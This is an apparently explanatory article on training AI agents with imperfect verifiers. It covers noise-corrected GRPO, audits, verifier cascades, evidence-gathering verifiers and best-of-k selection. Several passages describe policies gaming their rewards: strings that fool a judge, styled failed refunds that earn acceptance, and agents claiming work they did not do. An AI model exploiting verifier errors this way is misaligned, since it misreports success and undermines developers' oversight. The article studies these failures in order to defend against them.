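On average, training lowers the probability of failures and has no direct effect on successes. Successes still become more likely because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1. The average update points in the same direction as it would with an oracle but is only J times as large.

The two weights are always 1 apart, so they never become extreme the way the backward values do. But the average difference between successes and failures shrinks to J, so both corrections have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

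An error in the estimated FNR also does little harm. If the developer put the refund verifier's FNR at 15%, the weights would be 0.15 and −0.85. The weights would average 0.05 for successes and −0.65 for failures, still 0.7 apart. In Cai and colleagues' tests, a wrong FNR barely changed the scores under the forward correction, while overestimating the error rates hurt the backward correction.

### Why normalization cancels a correction

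Both corrections only shift and stretch the original rewards. The backward one subtracts 0.2 and divides by 0.7, and the forward one subtracts 0.9. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which undoes both. If the verifier accepts two of eight attempts, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 with the original 1s and 0s, the backward-corrected rewards or the forward weights. A developer who applied either correction before this step would unknowingly get the same training updates as with no correction.

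Cai and colleagues therefore don't divide by the group's standard deviation. In the same group, with the fixed scale set to 1, the backward correction gives +1.22 to each accepted attempt and −0.41 to each rejected one. The forward correction gives +0.1 and −0.9. The forward correction also doesn't subtract the group mean, so when the verifier rejects all eight attempts, it makes all eight less likely, whereas standard GRPO gets no training signal from the group. In theory, adding the same constant to every weight doesn't change the average update, but it can change the update from a finite batch.

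### What the corrections achieved

Cai and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems and averaged their scores over six benchmarks. They first flipped verdicts at random, with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, so J was 0.7, as in the refund example. Both corrections led to higher scores than uncorrected training and came close to the scores from training with clean rewards.

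The uncorrected runs did worse than a J of 0.7 would suggest. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 73.9% on school science questions before training, 43.9% after uncorrected training and about 74% after training with either correction. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, by contrast, a model trained with the same J kept nearly three quarters of the gain from clean verdicts. The uncorrected setup may have been unstable for some other reason, and the corrections may have helped partly by changing the reward scaling.

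In another test, the FPR was always 20%, but the FNR was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. So the corrections can still help when the error rates vary somewhat. J was positive for every format, so a negative J again can't be the reason uncorrected training lowered the score.

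The tests with real verifiers used a rule-based answer checker. Cai and colleagues estimated its FNR during training by rechecking a random 10% of its rejections, which they call an appeals mechanism. They rechecked with TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that Xu and colleagues trained to spot false rejections. Single batches are too small to give precise estimates, so Cai and colleagues blended each new estimate into a running average. In the earlier example with 38 rechecked refunds, a single estimate of the FNR could range from about 3% to 14%.

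| Model | Untrained | Rule alone | Model judge alone | Rule and appeals | Appeals with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the rule alone. With eight attempts at each problem, it scored higher for two models and slightly lower for the other two.

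The paper's appendix suggests why the model judge did poorly as the only source of reward. On 500 answers, a model verifier wrongly accepted 168 and wrongly rejected 81. Gupta and Joshi report these as error rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, but they are shares of all 500 answers. However many of the answers were correct, this verifier's J cannot have been above 0.04, which is at best barely better than chance. By the same reasoning, the rule's FNR on these answers was at least 16%, not 10.4%.

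Appeals without the correction did worse than the rule alone for three of the four models, which is odd for a method that repairs false rejections. TinyV may have overturned many correct rejections. In the corrected run of the smallest Qwen model, appeals made up 9.3% of all attempts. If the run rechecked 10% of rejections, as in the paper, the rule had rejected 93% of attempts. TinyV overturned 27% of the rejections it rechecked. If those decisions were all correct, the rule's FNR was about 78%, far above any direct measurement of answer matching in mathematics. Alternatively, the run may have used a different sampling rate from the paper's.

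### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues use the same corrected reward as the backward correction but measure both of the verifier's error rates before training. They set aside 20% of the training problems, corrupt half of the correct answers by changing numbers or adding bugs, and count the verifier's mistakes. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this gives 747 correct and 747 corrupted answers. They then train on the remaining problems without an answer key.

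Their method comes in two versions. One uses Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, so the correction survives. The other keeps the division but replaces the observed standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under an oracle. To get this, they take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part that the verifier's errors added. For the refund verifier and an agent with a 60% success rate, that gives

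$$\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{0.7^2} - \frac{0.6 \times 0.09 + 0.4 \times 0.16}{0.7^2} = 0.48 - 0.24 = 0.24$$

This is the variance of an oracle's rewards, 0.6 × 0.4. Dividing by its square root raises the gap between the average advantages of successes and failures from 1.44 to 2.04, the same as with an oracle.

In small groups, the formula can give a negative number, which is impossible for a variance. For example, it gives about −0.09 if the verifier accepts one of eight attempts. El Mansouri and colleagues replace such values with a small positive number. If that number is too small, dividing by it would produce very large advantages.

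They tested the Dr. GRPO version with three reward models and converted each model's scores to verdicts of 1 or 0. The first two models graded answers to GSM8K, and the third graded programs.

| Reward model | FPR | FNR | Trained model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6% | 32.4% | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0% | 39.2% | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
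| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 53.0% | 23.3% | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| | | | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

When the noise came from random flips instead of reward models, the corrected run scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. For Llama-3.2-1B with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, the correction raised the score from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% from training with clean rewards. Removing noise can't by itself explain a score higher than the one from clean rewards, and El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a form of regularization.

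### Whether a correction only rescales the update

Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels the shift in the corrected reward and leaves only the division by J. For the refund verifier, the correction therefore just multiplies the reward's contribution to the gradient by 1.43. A developer could do that without measuring any error rates, by raising the learning rate and reducing the KL penalty to match. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such a constant factor can be absorbed into the learning rate or seen as changing the balance between the reward and the penalty. They used AdamW, which largely compensates for the gradient's overall size, so in their setup the factor would mainly change that balance.

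This would explain how a corrected run could beat one with clean rewards, if the original settings were too cautious for that model. Nobody has shown that the corrections still help once a developer has tuned the learning rate and the penalty to suit the noisy rewards. For the refund agent, trying a few settings is the easier first step.

The same objection doesn't apply to the version of noise-corrected GRPO that uses the estimated standard deviation, because that version also changes how much weight each task gets. The refund verifier weakens the signal most on tasks where the agent nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, so the correction increases the weight of those tasks the most.

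But the evidence for this version is thin. El Mansouri and colleagues compared it with uncorrected training and with a run that corrected the rewards but kept the ordinary normalization. By their algebra, that last run is equivalent to uncorrected training, yet with one reward model it scored 72.8% and the uncorrected run 76.5%. They interpret the drop as a sign that correcting the rewards alone is harmful, but because the two methods are equivalent, it more likely reflects variation between runs. The full version gained 2.2 to 2.8 points in three comparisons, which is less than this 3.7-point difference.

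### Errors that no rescaling can fix

When J is above 0, neither correction can turn a wrong verdict into a right one. If the goal record for a refund is wrong and the verifier follows it, the forward correction gives a correct refund −0.9 and a wrong refund that matches the record +0.1, so training still favours the wrong refund. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed in this way on Zhu and Kang's answer keys, which contained the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

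Exploitable false positives cause the same problem. If a judge accepts every reply in a certain style, the backward correction gives all those replies a reward of 1.143. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias depends on how closely the verifier's errors are related to what makes an output more likely, and they recommend strengthening the verifier when the two are closely related. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against an exploitable error.

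The better-tested repairs for such errors target specific loopholes. Li and colleagues searched for strings that made a judge accept any answer, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses with the original judge recurred. But a new search found other strings that still fooled the fine-tuned judges 9% to 31% of the time. Thaman tightened the graders of tool-using agents and reduced exploits from 6.5% of episodes to 0.8% without lowering task success. The refund agent's final-state check needs a similar fix, such as a program that searches the conversation for the customer's confirmation and rejects any refund issued before it.

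### A rule first, then a model

Rules mostly err by rejecting correct work, so a common design lets the rule decide first and has a model recheck its rejections. Xu and colleagues explain why this helps early in training, when their answer checker rejected every attempt on about half of the problems. When language models regraded the same attempts, only 35% of problems had no correct attempt. GRPO learned nothing from the 15% of problems that made up the difference, even though the model being trained had already produced a correct answer to each.

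The gains so far are modest. Gupta and Joshi report that rechecking with TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues' combined verifier added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. TinyV adds little training time because it is small and rechecks only rejected answers, but its false positive rate is unreported.

That missing number is the important one because rechecking rejections can only add acceptances. Suppose a second model accepts 80% of successful refunds and 10% of failed ones, and its errors are unrelated to the refund verifier's. The developer can use the second model to recheck either the verifier's rejections or its acceptances.

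| What the second model rechecks | FPR | FNR | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 10% | 0.70 | 87% |
| The 380 rejections | 28% | 2% | 0.70 | 84% |
| The 620 acceptances | 2% | 28% | 0.70 | 98% |

Rechecking the rejections rescues 48 good refunds but also lets in 32 bad ones, and J doesn't improve at all. In general, it improves J only if

$$\frac{\text{share of rejected failures overturned}}{\text{share of rejected successes overturned}} < \frac{\text{FNR}}{1 - \text{FPR}}$$

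where the rates on the right are those of the first verifier. For the refund verifier, the limit is 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. The second model's ratio is 0.10/0.80 too, so it only breaks even. The fewer correct episodes the first verifier rejects, the more accurate the second one has to be.

All three designs have the same J but different risks. When the second model rechecks rejections, a failed episode earns a reward if either verifier accepts it, so the policy can exploit the errors of either one. When the second model rechecks acceptances, both verifiers must accept a failed episode for it to earn a reward. The refund verifier accepts a fifth of failures, so its developer should probably start by rechecking acceptances, even though there are more of them and the FNR would rise. Rechecking rejections makes more sense for an answer-matching rule that almost never accepts a wrong answer.

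### Why a more accurate verifier can train a worse policy

Gupta and Joshi collect several results suggesting that accuracy on a fixed set of labelled episodes is an unreliable basis for choosing between verifiers. A verifier called xVerify was far more accurate than a standard rule at classifying answers, but as a reward it added only 0.8 points. In another case, a policy in training exploited a reward model that had withstood deliberate attacks. A judge that worked through a checklist trained better policies than specialized reward models that scored higher on a standard accuracy benchmark.

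One reason is that accuracy on a fixed set weights each error by how often it occurs there, and training changes that frequency. Suppose one verifier for the refund agent makes 140 random errors in 1,000 episodes, as in the running example, and another makes 32, accepting 20 failures written in a certain style and rejecting 12 successes at random. Their accuracies are 86% and 97%. If the agent repeatedly imitates its accepted episodes, its success rate approaches 100% with the first verifier. With the second, it improves faster at the start, so that verifier would be the better choice for a short training run. But the styled failures always earn a reward, while successes do so only 98% of the time, and after 169 rounds the styled failures outnumber the successes.

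A more accurate verifier can also make little difference to training. GRPO compares rewards within a group of attempts at the same task, so a better verifier helps most when it separates the good attempts in a group from the bad ones. A labelled set with one attempt per task doesn't measure this separation.

Accuracy is still useful for ruling out bad verifiers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A developer can then run a short training session with each remaining verifier and have reviewers label a blind sample of the final episodes. The verifier to keep is the one whose agent has the highest true success rate, even if another verifier scored higher on the fixed set.

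## Working with expensive or missing verification

Each of these repairs uses some trustworthy verdicts, which cost money. When a good verdict costs a hundred times as much as a poor one, the developer has to choose which episodes get a good one. Some tasks have no verifier, so the developer has to build one or do without.

### A budget for 50,000 refunds

Suppose a training run produces 50,000 refund episodes. A human reviewer charges $2 an episode and always agrees with the auditor. A model judge costs $0.02 an episode and has the refund verifier's error rates. (These prices are invented.) The judge accepts 31,000 episodes, including 4,000 it should have rejected, and rejects 19,000, including 3,000 it should have accepted.

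| Design | Cost | Wrong acceptances left | Wrong rejections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans review everything | $100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge alone | $1,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Judge, and humans review 10% of rejections | $4,800 | 4,000 | 2,700 |
| Judge, and humans review 10% of acceptances | $7,200 | 3,600 | 3,000 |

Reviewing a tenth of the rejections costs nearly five times as much as the judge alone and corrects only 300 of 7,000 wrong verdicts. The reviewers correct one in ten wrong rejections, which lowers the FNR from 10% to 9%. They never review accepted episodes, so they catch no wrong acceptances and the FPR stays at 20%.

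The 1,900 reviews also provide an estimate of the FNR, but 200 would be enough for that. If the reviewers spent the other 1,700 on accepted episodes, they would find about 220 wrong acceptances. Each correction would cost $15.50, compared with $12.67 among rejections. Correcting wrong acceptances is probably still the better use of the money, because each correction removes a reward that the agent might learn to earn on purpose.

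### What an occasional oracle can do

Random audits can make a trick unprofitable even if they catch only a few cases of it. In the earlier simulation, a judge accepted every failed refund written in a certain style but only 90% of real successes. Suppose reviewers now check a random share f of the accepted episodes and set the reward to 0 when they find a failure. A styled failure then earns 1 − f on average, and a success still earns 0.9. The style stops gaining on real successes when

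$$1 - f < 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f > 10\%$$

Auditing a tenth of the acceptances adds $6,200 to the cost of the judge. Auditing a tenth of the rejections raises the average reward for a success only to 0.91, so the style would still receive a higher reward.

The 10% threshold is probably too low for real training. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the verifier that accepted any output containing "python" never rejected a correct answer, so by the reasoning behind the threshold, even rare audits should have been enough. But training was still badly slowed when the verifier accepted this trick 80% of the time, which is how often it would be rewarded if a random fifth of accepted outputs were audited. Training was almost normal only at 50%, equivalent to auditing half. The untrained models solved only about a fifth of the problems, so the trick was rewarded far more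 often than attempts to solve them. A refund agent that already succeeds 60% of the time may need fewer audits.

A developer could also use the oracle to grade every attempt in some training steps. Reviewing every twentieth step would cost $5,000 over the run. How much this helps should depend on how training with the judge changes the policy between those steps. If that training has plateaued, the policy barely changes between them, and the attempts the oracle grades still include both successes and failures, so the policy can keep improving, though slowly.

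When training collapses, the steps scored by the judge push the policy towards failure, and the steps scored by the oracle have to outweigh them. That should take much more frequent oracle checks. The checks also have to start while some attempts still succeed, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt fails, even if the oracle scores it correctly.

### Cascades and shared blind spots

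In a cascade, a cheap verifier judges every episode and passes some of them to a more expensive one. If the cheap verifier costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share e of episodes moves up, the average cost per episode is

$$c_1 + e \times c_2$$

A cascade works well when the cheap verifier's errors are concentrated in the episodes it passes to the more expensive one. Suppose the refund judge marks 10,000 of the 50,000 episodes as uncertain, and 4,200 of its 7,000 errors are among them. Human review of those episodes costs $20,000, or $4.76 per corrected error. Reviewing 10,000 random episodes would correct only 1,400 errors, at $14.29 each.

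However, the judge made the other 2,800 errors confidently, so nobody reviews them. If a certain style of reply makes the judge both wrong and confident, the agent can use that style without its episodes reaching the second verifier. A cascade therefore still needs random audits of the episodes that stop at the first stage.

The second verifier may also repeat the first one's mistakes. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rechecked a quick judge's rejections with a slower verifier that searches for evidence. On 715 recorded web episodes, the quick judge rejected 431, and 50 of those rejections contradicted the benchmark's labels. The slower verifier repeated 17 of these 50 apparent mistakes and confirmed only about half of the rejections that matched the labels (195 of 381). On a set with human labels, it repeated 13 of the quick judge's 101 mistakes. The web labels came from automatic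 checkers, so faulty labels may explain part of the difference between the two sets.

Using a stronger model as the second verifier fixes only some shared errors. Sun and colleagues, who developed Agent-as-a-Verifier, rejudged some attempts with a stronger model in every role. The stronger model corrected several mistakes, but both models accepted a faulty database repair after checking it against the agent's own repaired database. Both also rejected a correct video program for importing a basic Python module that the task hadn't listed.

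Adding a verifier run that sees different evidence seems to help more than repeating the same kind of run. On a selection of difficult phone episodes, adding a VeriCUA run that could inspect images raised agreement with the official labels to 87%, which was higher than with the same number of runs without images. For the refund agent, a judge that has read the conversation should therefore pass doubtful cases to a verifier that reads the database.

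### Verifiers that gather evidence

Several recent verifiers are themselves tool-using agents. They look for evidence after an attempt ends instead of judging whatever somebody put in their prompt. VeriCUA, which judges agents that operate computers and phones, works in four steps:

1. It explores the apps and files to learn where relevant information is stored.
2. It turns the instruction into a list of requirements.
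3. It checks each requirement by reading the screen, files or databases, and uses each result to decide what to check next.
4. A fixed rule combines the findings. When the verifier has access to the live machine, a requirement is met if one lasting record, such as a saved file, confirms it, and unmet if two separate checks contradict it. Otherwise it stays unknown.

VeriCUA can use the agent's own report of success to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. If at least one mandatory requirement remains unknown and none is found to be unmet, VeriCUA abstains.

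The researchers compared it with a judge given only the final screenshot and with a checking script that a model wrote for each task. The false negative rates and J below follow from their published figures, which count abstentions as rejections.

| Environment | Verifier | FPR | FNR | J | Episodes decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | Screenshot judge | 15% | 30% | 0.54 | 100% |
| | Generated script | 17% | 15% | 0.68 | 100% |
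| | VeriCUA | 8% | 12% | 0.80 | 82% |
| Desktop apps | Screenshot judge | 28% | 25% | 0.47 | 100% |
| | Generated script | 26% | 22% | 0.52 | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 14% | 29% | 0.57 | 78% |
| Scientific software | Screenshot judge | 25% | 40% | 0.35 | 100% |
| | Generated script | 22% | 28% | 0.51 | 100% |
| | VeriCUA | 5% | 40% | 0.55 | 70% |

VeriCUA has the lowest FPR everywhere, but outside the phone apps its J is only slightly higher than the script's. Much of its advantage there comes from declining to accept doubtful episodes. When it reached a verdict, it was right 89% to 95% of the time. Its true FPR on desktop apps is probably lower than the measured 14%, because the researchers attribute about 18 of the 28 acceptances counted as wrong to errors in the official checker.

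VeriCUA decided 45% of episodes when it could see only the phone's screen. Letting it read files and databases as well raised this to 82% without increasing wrong acceptances.

Sanayei and colleagues put more emphasis on checking the evidence. In their evidence-first system, an investigator searches the final state and the record of the agent's actions, then makes specific claims, each with a source. A separate verifier checks every claim against its source, and a verdict can rest only on claims that pass. For example, if the investigator claimed that an account lookup had returned $200 but the record showed $250, the system would discard the claim.

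The verifier was tested on 100 personal-assistant episodes with 2,586 human-labelled criteria, about 26 per episode. Its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted about 3% of the criteria the agent had failed and wrongly rejected about 3% of those the agent had met. In 48 of its 65 disagreements with the human labels, it had read the criterion more strictly than the annotators. If the disagreements were spread at random, nearly half the episodes would contain at least one, so a reward that required every criterion would be less accurate than the 3% error rates suggest.

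The researchers also planted faults in other episodes, such as an agent claiming work it hadn't done. The system detected 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of matching clean episodes. The best competing judge, which received the full record in its prompt, detected 84% with 13% false alarms. In a separate test, turning off the checks on claims cut the cost by 40% and lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.96 to 0.93. Removing access to the record of actions lowered F1 by 0.15. When money is short, it therefore makes more sense to drop the checks on claims than access to the record.

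Agent-as-a-Verifier goes furthest in separating the roles. One model lists what the task requires without seeing the agent's account, so the agent can't narrow its own goal. Other models challenge this list, propose checks, run them and review the results. An ordinary program then computes the verdict, and any check that crashes or can't run counts as no evidence. In the earlier selection test, Agent-as-a-Verifier succeeded on 30 of 36 tasks, compared with 24 for a scoring method that used the same model. That test measured ranking, so it doesn't give an FPR or FNR.

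This approach can also find errors that the official tests miss. One agent wrote a fast program for a matrix calculation, and it passed every test. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one where the program broke a condition stated in the task. But the verifier got six tasks wrong, and in two of them it accepted a failed attempt because it assumed the agent's results were correct.

### The price of evidence and the use of abstentions

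Gathering evidence is slow and expensive. VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds on each phone episode, and its developers estimate that it costs roughly ten times as much as a single call to a judge. Agent-as-a-Verifier took tens of minutes to check an attempt that had taken the agent about three minutes. With its strongest model, Sanayei and colleagues' system cost $297.69 for 100 episodes, or nearly $3 each. At that rate, checking the 50,000 refunds would cost about $149,000, more than the human reviewers in the invented example would cost. A refund would probably need far fewer than 26 criteria, which would lower the price.

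Human review of a verifier's abstentions can cost more than the verifier itself. A verifier like VeriCUA, at ten times the refund judge's price, would cost $10,000 for the whole run. If it abstained on a fifth of the episodes, human review of those would add $20,000.

Without that review, the developer has to decide how to treat abstentions in training. Treating them as failures adds false negatives, but it also rewards the agent for leaving evidence, for example by getting an explicit confirmation from the customer. Leaving those episodes out avoids the false negatives, but an agent that fails without leaving evidence escapes the penalty. Treating abstentions as failures is therefore safer when the agent controls whether evidence exists. When evidence is missing for a reason outside the agent's control, such as a logging fault, the developer should leave the episode out. The evidence-first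 system already treats abstentions as failures, because it marks every unresolved criterion as unmet.

None of these three studies trained a policy on its verifier's verdicts. Sanayei and colleagues warn that text written by an agent could still mislead the parts of their system that rely on a model. Their tests with planted faults also don't measure how well the system would resist a policy trained to exploit it.

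### Generating a checker for a new task

An agent that searches for evidence repeats most of its work for every episode. A checking program takes almost no compute to rerun, but someone has to write it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) assigns the writing to a coding agent that sees the task and the starting environment, but no attempts or reference solution.

Veritas gives the coding agent three kinds of help. A header lists the evidence that the checker will receive, with an instruction to trust the database over the conversation when both bear on a requirement. A library of 19,603 professional and policy rules covers obligations that the task may leave out, such as an agent's duty to get confirmation before making a refund. Under nine writing principles, the coding agent should check outcomes, reject attempts that do nothing and accept correct work in an unexpected form.

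The system then runs a brief test and requests one repair if the checker crashes or accepts an attempt known to be wrong, such as an untouched starting environment. For τ²-bench tasks, the test only confirms that the file loads. It can't detect a checker that rejects correct attempts.

To find that out, Zhang and colleagues built separate sets of attempts whose correct verdicts they knew. A developer could build a similar set for the cracked kettle:

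| Constructed attempt | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Refunds 40 dollars after the customer confirms | Accept |
| Does the same, with an extra order lookup | Accept |
| Does nothing | Reject |
| Refunds 41 dollars | Reject |
| Refunds 40 dollars without confirmation | Reject |
| Promises a refund but never issues it | Reject |

The developer should then delete one check from the program at a time. If the verdicts don't change, the set contains no attempt that tests the deleted check. Running the full set three times also exposes checkers that give inconsistent verdicts.

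The generated checkers were useful but far from perfect. Their agreement with official verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa with missing verdicts counted as errors, was 0.79 on τ²-bench and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The best coding agent without the three additions scored 0.73 and 0.39. The 0.06 lead on τ²-bench is smaller than the 0.08 difference between two runs of that unaided agent.

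The checkers' main fault was rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, they rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Providing more information without the writing principles made this worse. On τ²-bench, removing the principles lowered the kappa from 0.79 to 0.25, because the coding agent added more checks, which rejected more correct attempts.

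These errors cluster by task, because each task has its own checker. If a checker rejects the reference solution, it will probably reject most other correct attempts, and the agent will learn little from that task. A developer can remove many such tasks by running each checker on one correct attempt, though somebody has to produce that attempt. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested their checkers in training.

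When nobody knows the answer to a task, a checker can sometimes create a similar problem with a known answer. One task was to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from sensor signals. The Veritas checker simulated damage at three chosen points and tested whether the program found them. The shop could likewise create artificial orders for which its rules give only one correct refund.

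### Rewards from agreement or confidence

Some training methods use no outside verifier. With majority voting, the agent attempts a task several times, and each attempt that reaches the most common outcome gets a reward of 1. Other methods reward the model's confidence, measured, for example, by the average probability it gave to the words it wrote.

These rewards can help at first because a model's most common answer is often right even when single attempts vary. Suppose the refund agent succeeds 80% of the time on two thirds of requests. The other third involve delivery fees, and on these it succeeds only 20% of the time and otherwise makes the same mistake of refunding the fee, so its overall success rate is the usual 60%. With nine attempts at each request, the majority answer is right about 98% of the time on ordinary requests and wrong about 98% of the time on delivery fees. If training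 strengthens the most common outcome on each request, the results are roughly as follows.

| Requests | True success before | True success after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Delivery fees | 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| All | 60% | 67% | 80% | 100% |

The agent gains 7 points, but its true success rate can't exceed the share of requests on which the majority was right at the start. It also loses the correct answers it used to give occasionally on delivery fees. The reward looks the same for both kinds of request because it measures only agreement.

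Longer training can do more damage, because the agent uses the same parameters for every request. An agent that refused every refund would earn the full reward, because its attempts would all agree. Once the attempts within most groups agree, their advantages are close to zero, so those groups do little to preserve correct behaviour. The remaining groups still reward any habit that makes attempts more alike. Rewarding confidence has a similar weakness, because a stock or repetitive reply can be highly predictable without solving the task.

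A majority vote gives a wrong answer key when the model's most common answer is wrong, so it carries the same risk that Zhu and Kang found in keys containing the model's own mistakes. However, their keys were fixed, while a majority vote changes as the policy changes.

A few outside labels can help a lot if the developer chooses them well. Reviewers could check the majority outcome on 100 requests for $200 and would find about 33 wrong outcomes. They would probably notice that these involve delivery fees, and the developer could then remove such requests from training or write a rule for them.

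Spreading oracle labels at random works less well. The majority vote reverses nearly every verdict on delivery-fee requests, so by the same algebra as for flipped groups, oracle labels would have to replace the vote in more than half of the delivery-fee groups before training pushed in the right direction.

Labels can also help a developer decide when to stop training. Suppose the shop pays reviewers $400 to write the correct outcomes for 200 held-out requests, and a program compares the agent's results with them throughout training. The margin of error is about 6 or 7 points, which is too wide to confirm the gain in the example but narrow enough to detect a large drop in true success. If agreement keeps rising while true success falls, the developer should stop and return to an earlier version of the agent.

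### When to abstain, buy labels or leave a task out

For the refund agent, the following rules are a reasonable starting point:

- **Abstain on an episode** if the available evidence can't settle a required condition, for example because part of the conversation is missing. Reviewers should label a random sample of the abstentions. If most are successes, better logging may cost less than more review.
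- **Buy labels for measurement first.** Two hundred acceptances and 200 rejections cost $800. After that, reviewers should concentrate on accepted episodes, especially those with a phrase or sequence of tool calls that is becoming more common.
- **Stop buying labels** when the likely results would no longer change the reward, the choice of verifier or the decision to continue training.
- **Don't train on a task** if its checker rejects a known correct attempt or accepts one that does nothing, until somebody repairs it. The same applies to a whole kind of request if the labels can't show that J is above 0.
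- **Rewrite the task** if careful reviewers still disagree about what counts as success after seeing all the evidence.

If training leaves out the requests that are hardest to verify, the agent gets no practice on them. The shop should keep sending those requests to its staff, even if the agent has a high success rate on everything else.

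## Choosing among attempts without an oracle

A trained agent still fails on some requests. The shop can let it try each request several times, in copies of the database, and have the verifier choose which attempt to deliver. The benefit depends as much on the verifier as on the agent.

Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. Users get that success rate only if an oracle picks out a correct attempt whenever there is one. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had agents write code for mechanical parts, with three attempts for each combination of task, model and method. At least one attempt was correct for 81% of these combinations, and all three were correct for 54%. A user who received only one part would have got a correct one 68% of the time.

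### The precision of an accepted attempt

Suppose that some refund requests are so hard that the agent succeeds on only 10% of its attempts. It keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt or the tries run out, in which case the request goes to the shop's staff. If a is the chance of success, the verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability a(1 − FNR) and a wrong one with probability (1 − a)FPR. The precision is therefore one third, as it was for the weak agent earlier:

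$$\text{precision} = \frac{a(1-\text{FNR})}{a(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}} = \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.18} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The verifier accepts 27% of attempts, so it accepts one within five tries with probability 1 − 0.73⁵, or 79%. A third of the refunds delivered this way are correct. An oracle would deliver a correct refund with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and otherwise deliver nothing.

| Tries allowed | Oracle: correct | Refund verifier: correct | Refund verifier: wrong | Refund verifier: nothing |
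|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| No limit | 100% | 33% | 67% | 0% |

With the refund verifier, extra tries only turn abstentions into deliveries, and two thirds of those deliveries are wrong. Without a limit on tries, the search ends after 3.7 tries on average, compared with 10 with an oracle, because the verifier usually accepts a wrong refund before the agent produces a correct one. Using this verifier is still better than delivering every first attempt, since 90% of first attempts are wrong.

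Writing the precision as odds shows which property of the verifier matters:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{1-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The last fraction is 4.5 for the refund verifier. If a second model rechecks every acceptance, as in the earlier design with an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 28%, the fraction rises to 36 and the precision to 80%. J is 0.70 in both cases. In selection, a wrong rejection leads to another try, while a wrong acceptance ends the search.

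These figures assume that every attempt has the same 10% chance of success and that both the attempts and the verifier's errors are independent. If the agent instead always succeeded on a tenth of the hard requests and never on the others, even an oracle would deliver correct results for only 10% of them, however many tries the agent had. Five tries with the refund verifier would then deliver correct results for 10% and wrong results for 61%.

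Clustered verifier errors can have the opposite effect. If the verifier accepted every failure on a fifth of the requests and none on the rest, five tries would give 32% correct and 18% wrong. With unlimited tries, 82% would be correct, because on most requests the agent could keep trying until it succeeded. The limit on the share correct across a set of tasks is therefore the average of each task's precision, which can differ a lot from the precision of all accepted attempts pooled.

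### The ceiling in programming tasks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to check whether accepted programs were correct. They used at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then calculated how accurate each model would be if it could keep trying until a program passed the original tests.

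Weaker models had lower ceilings. Several could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries, because too many of their passing programs were wrong. The researchers speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass. The precision formula offers a simpler partial explanation. If two models' wrong programs pass at the same rate, the model that writes more wrong programs has lower precision.

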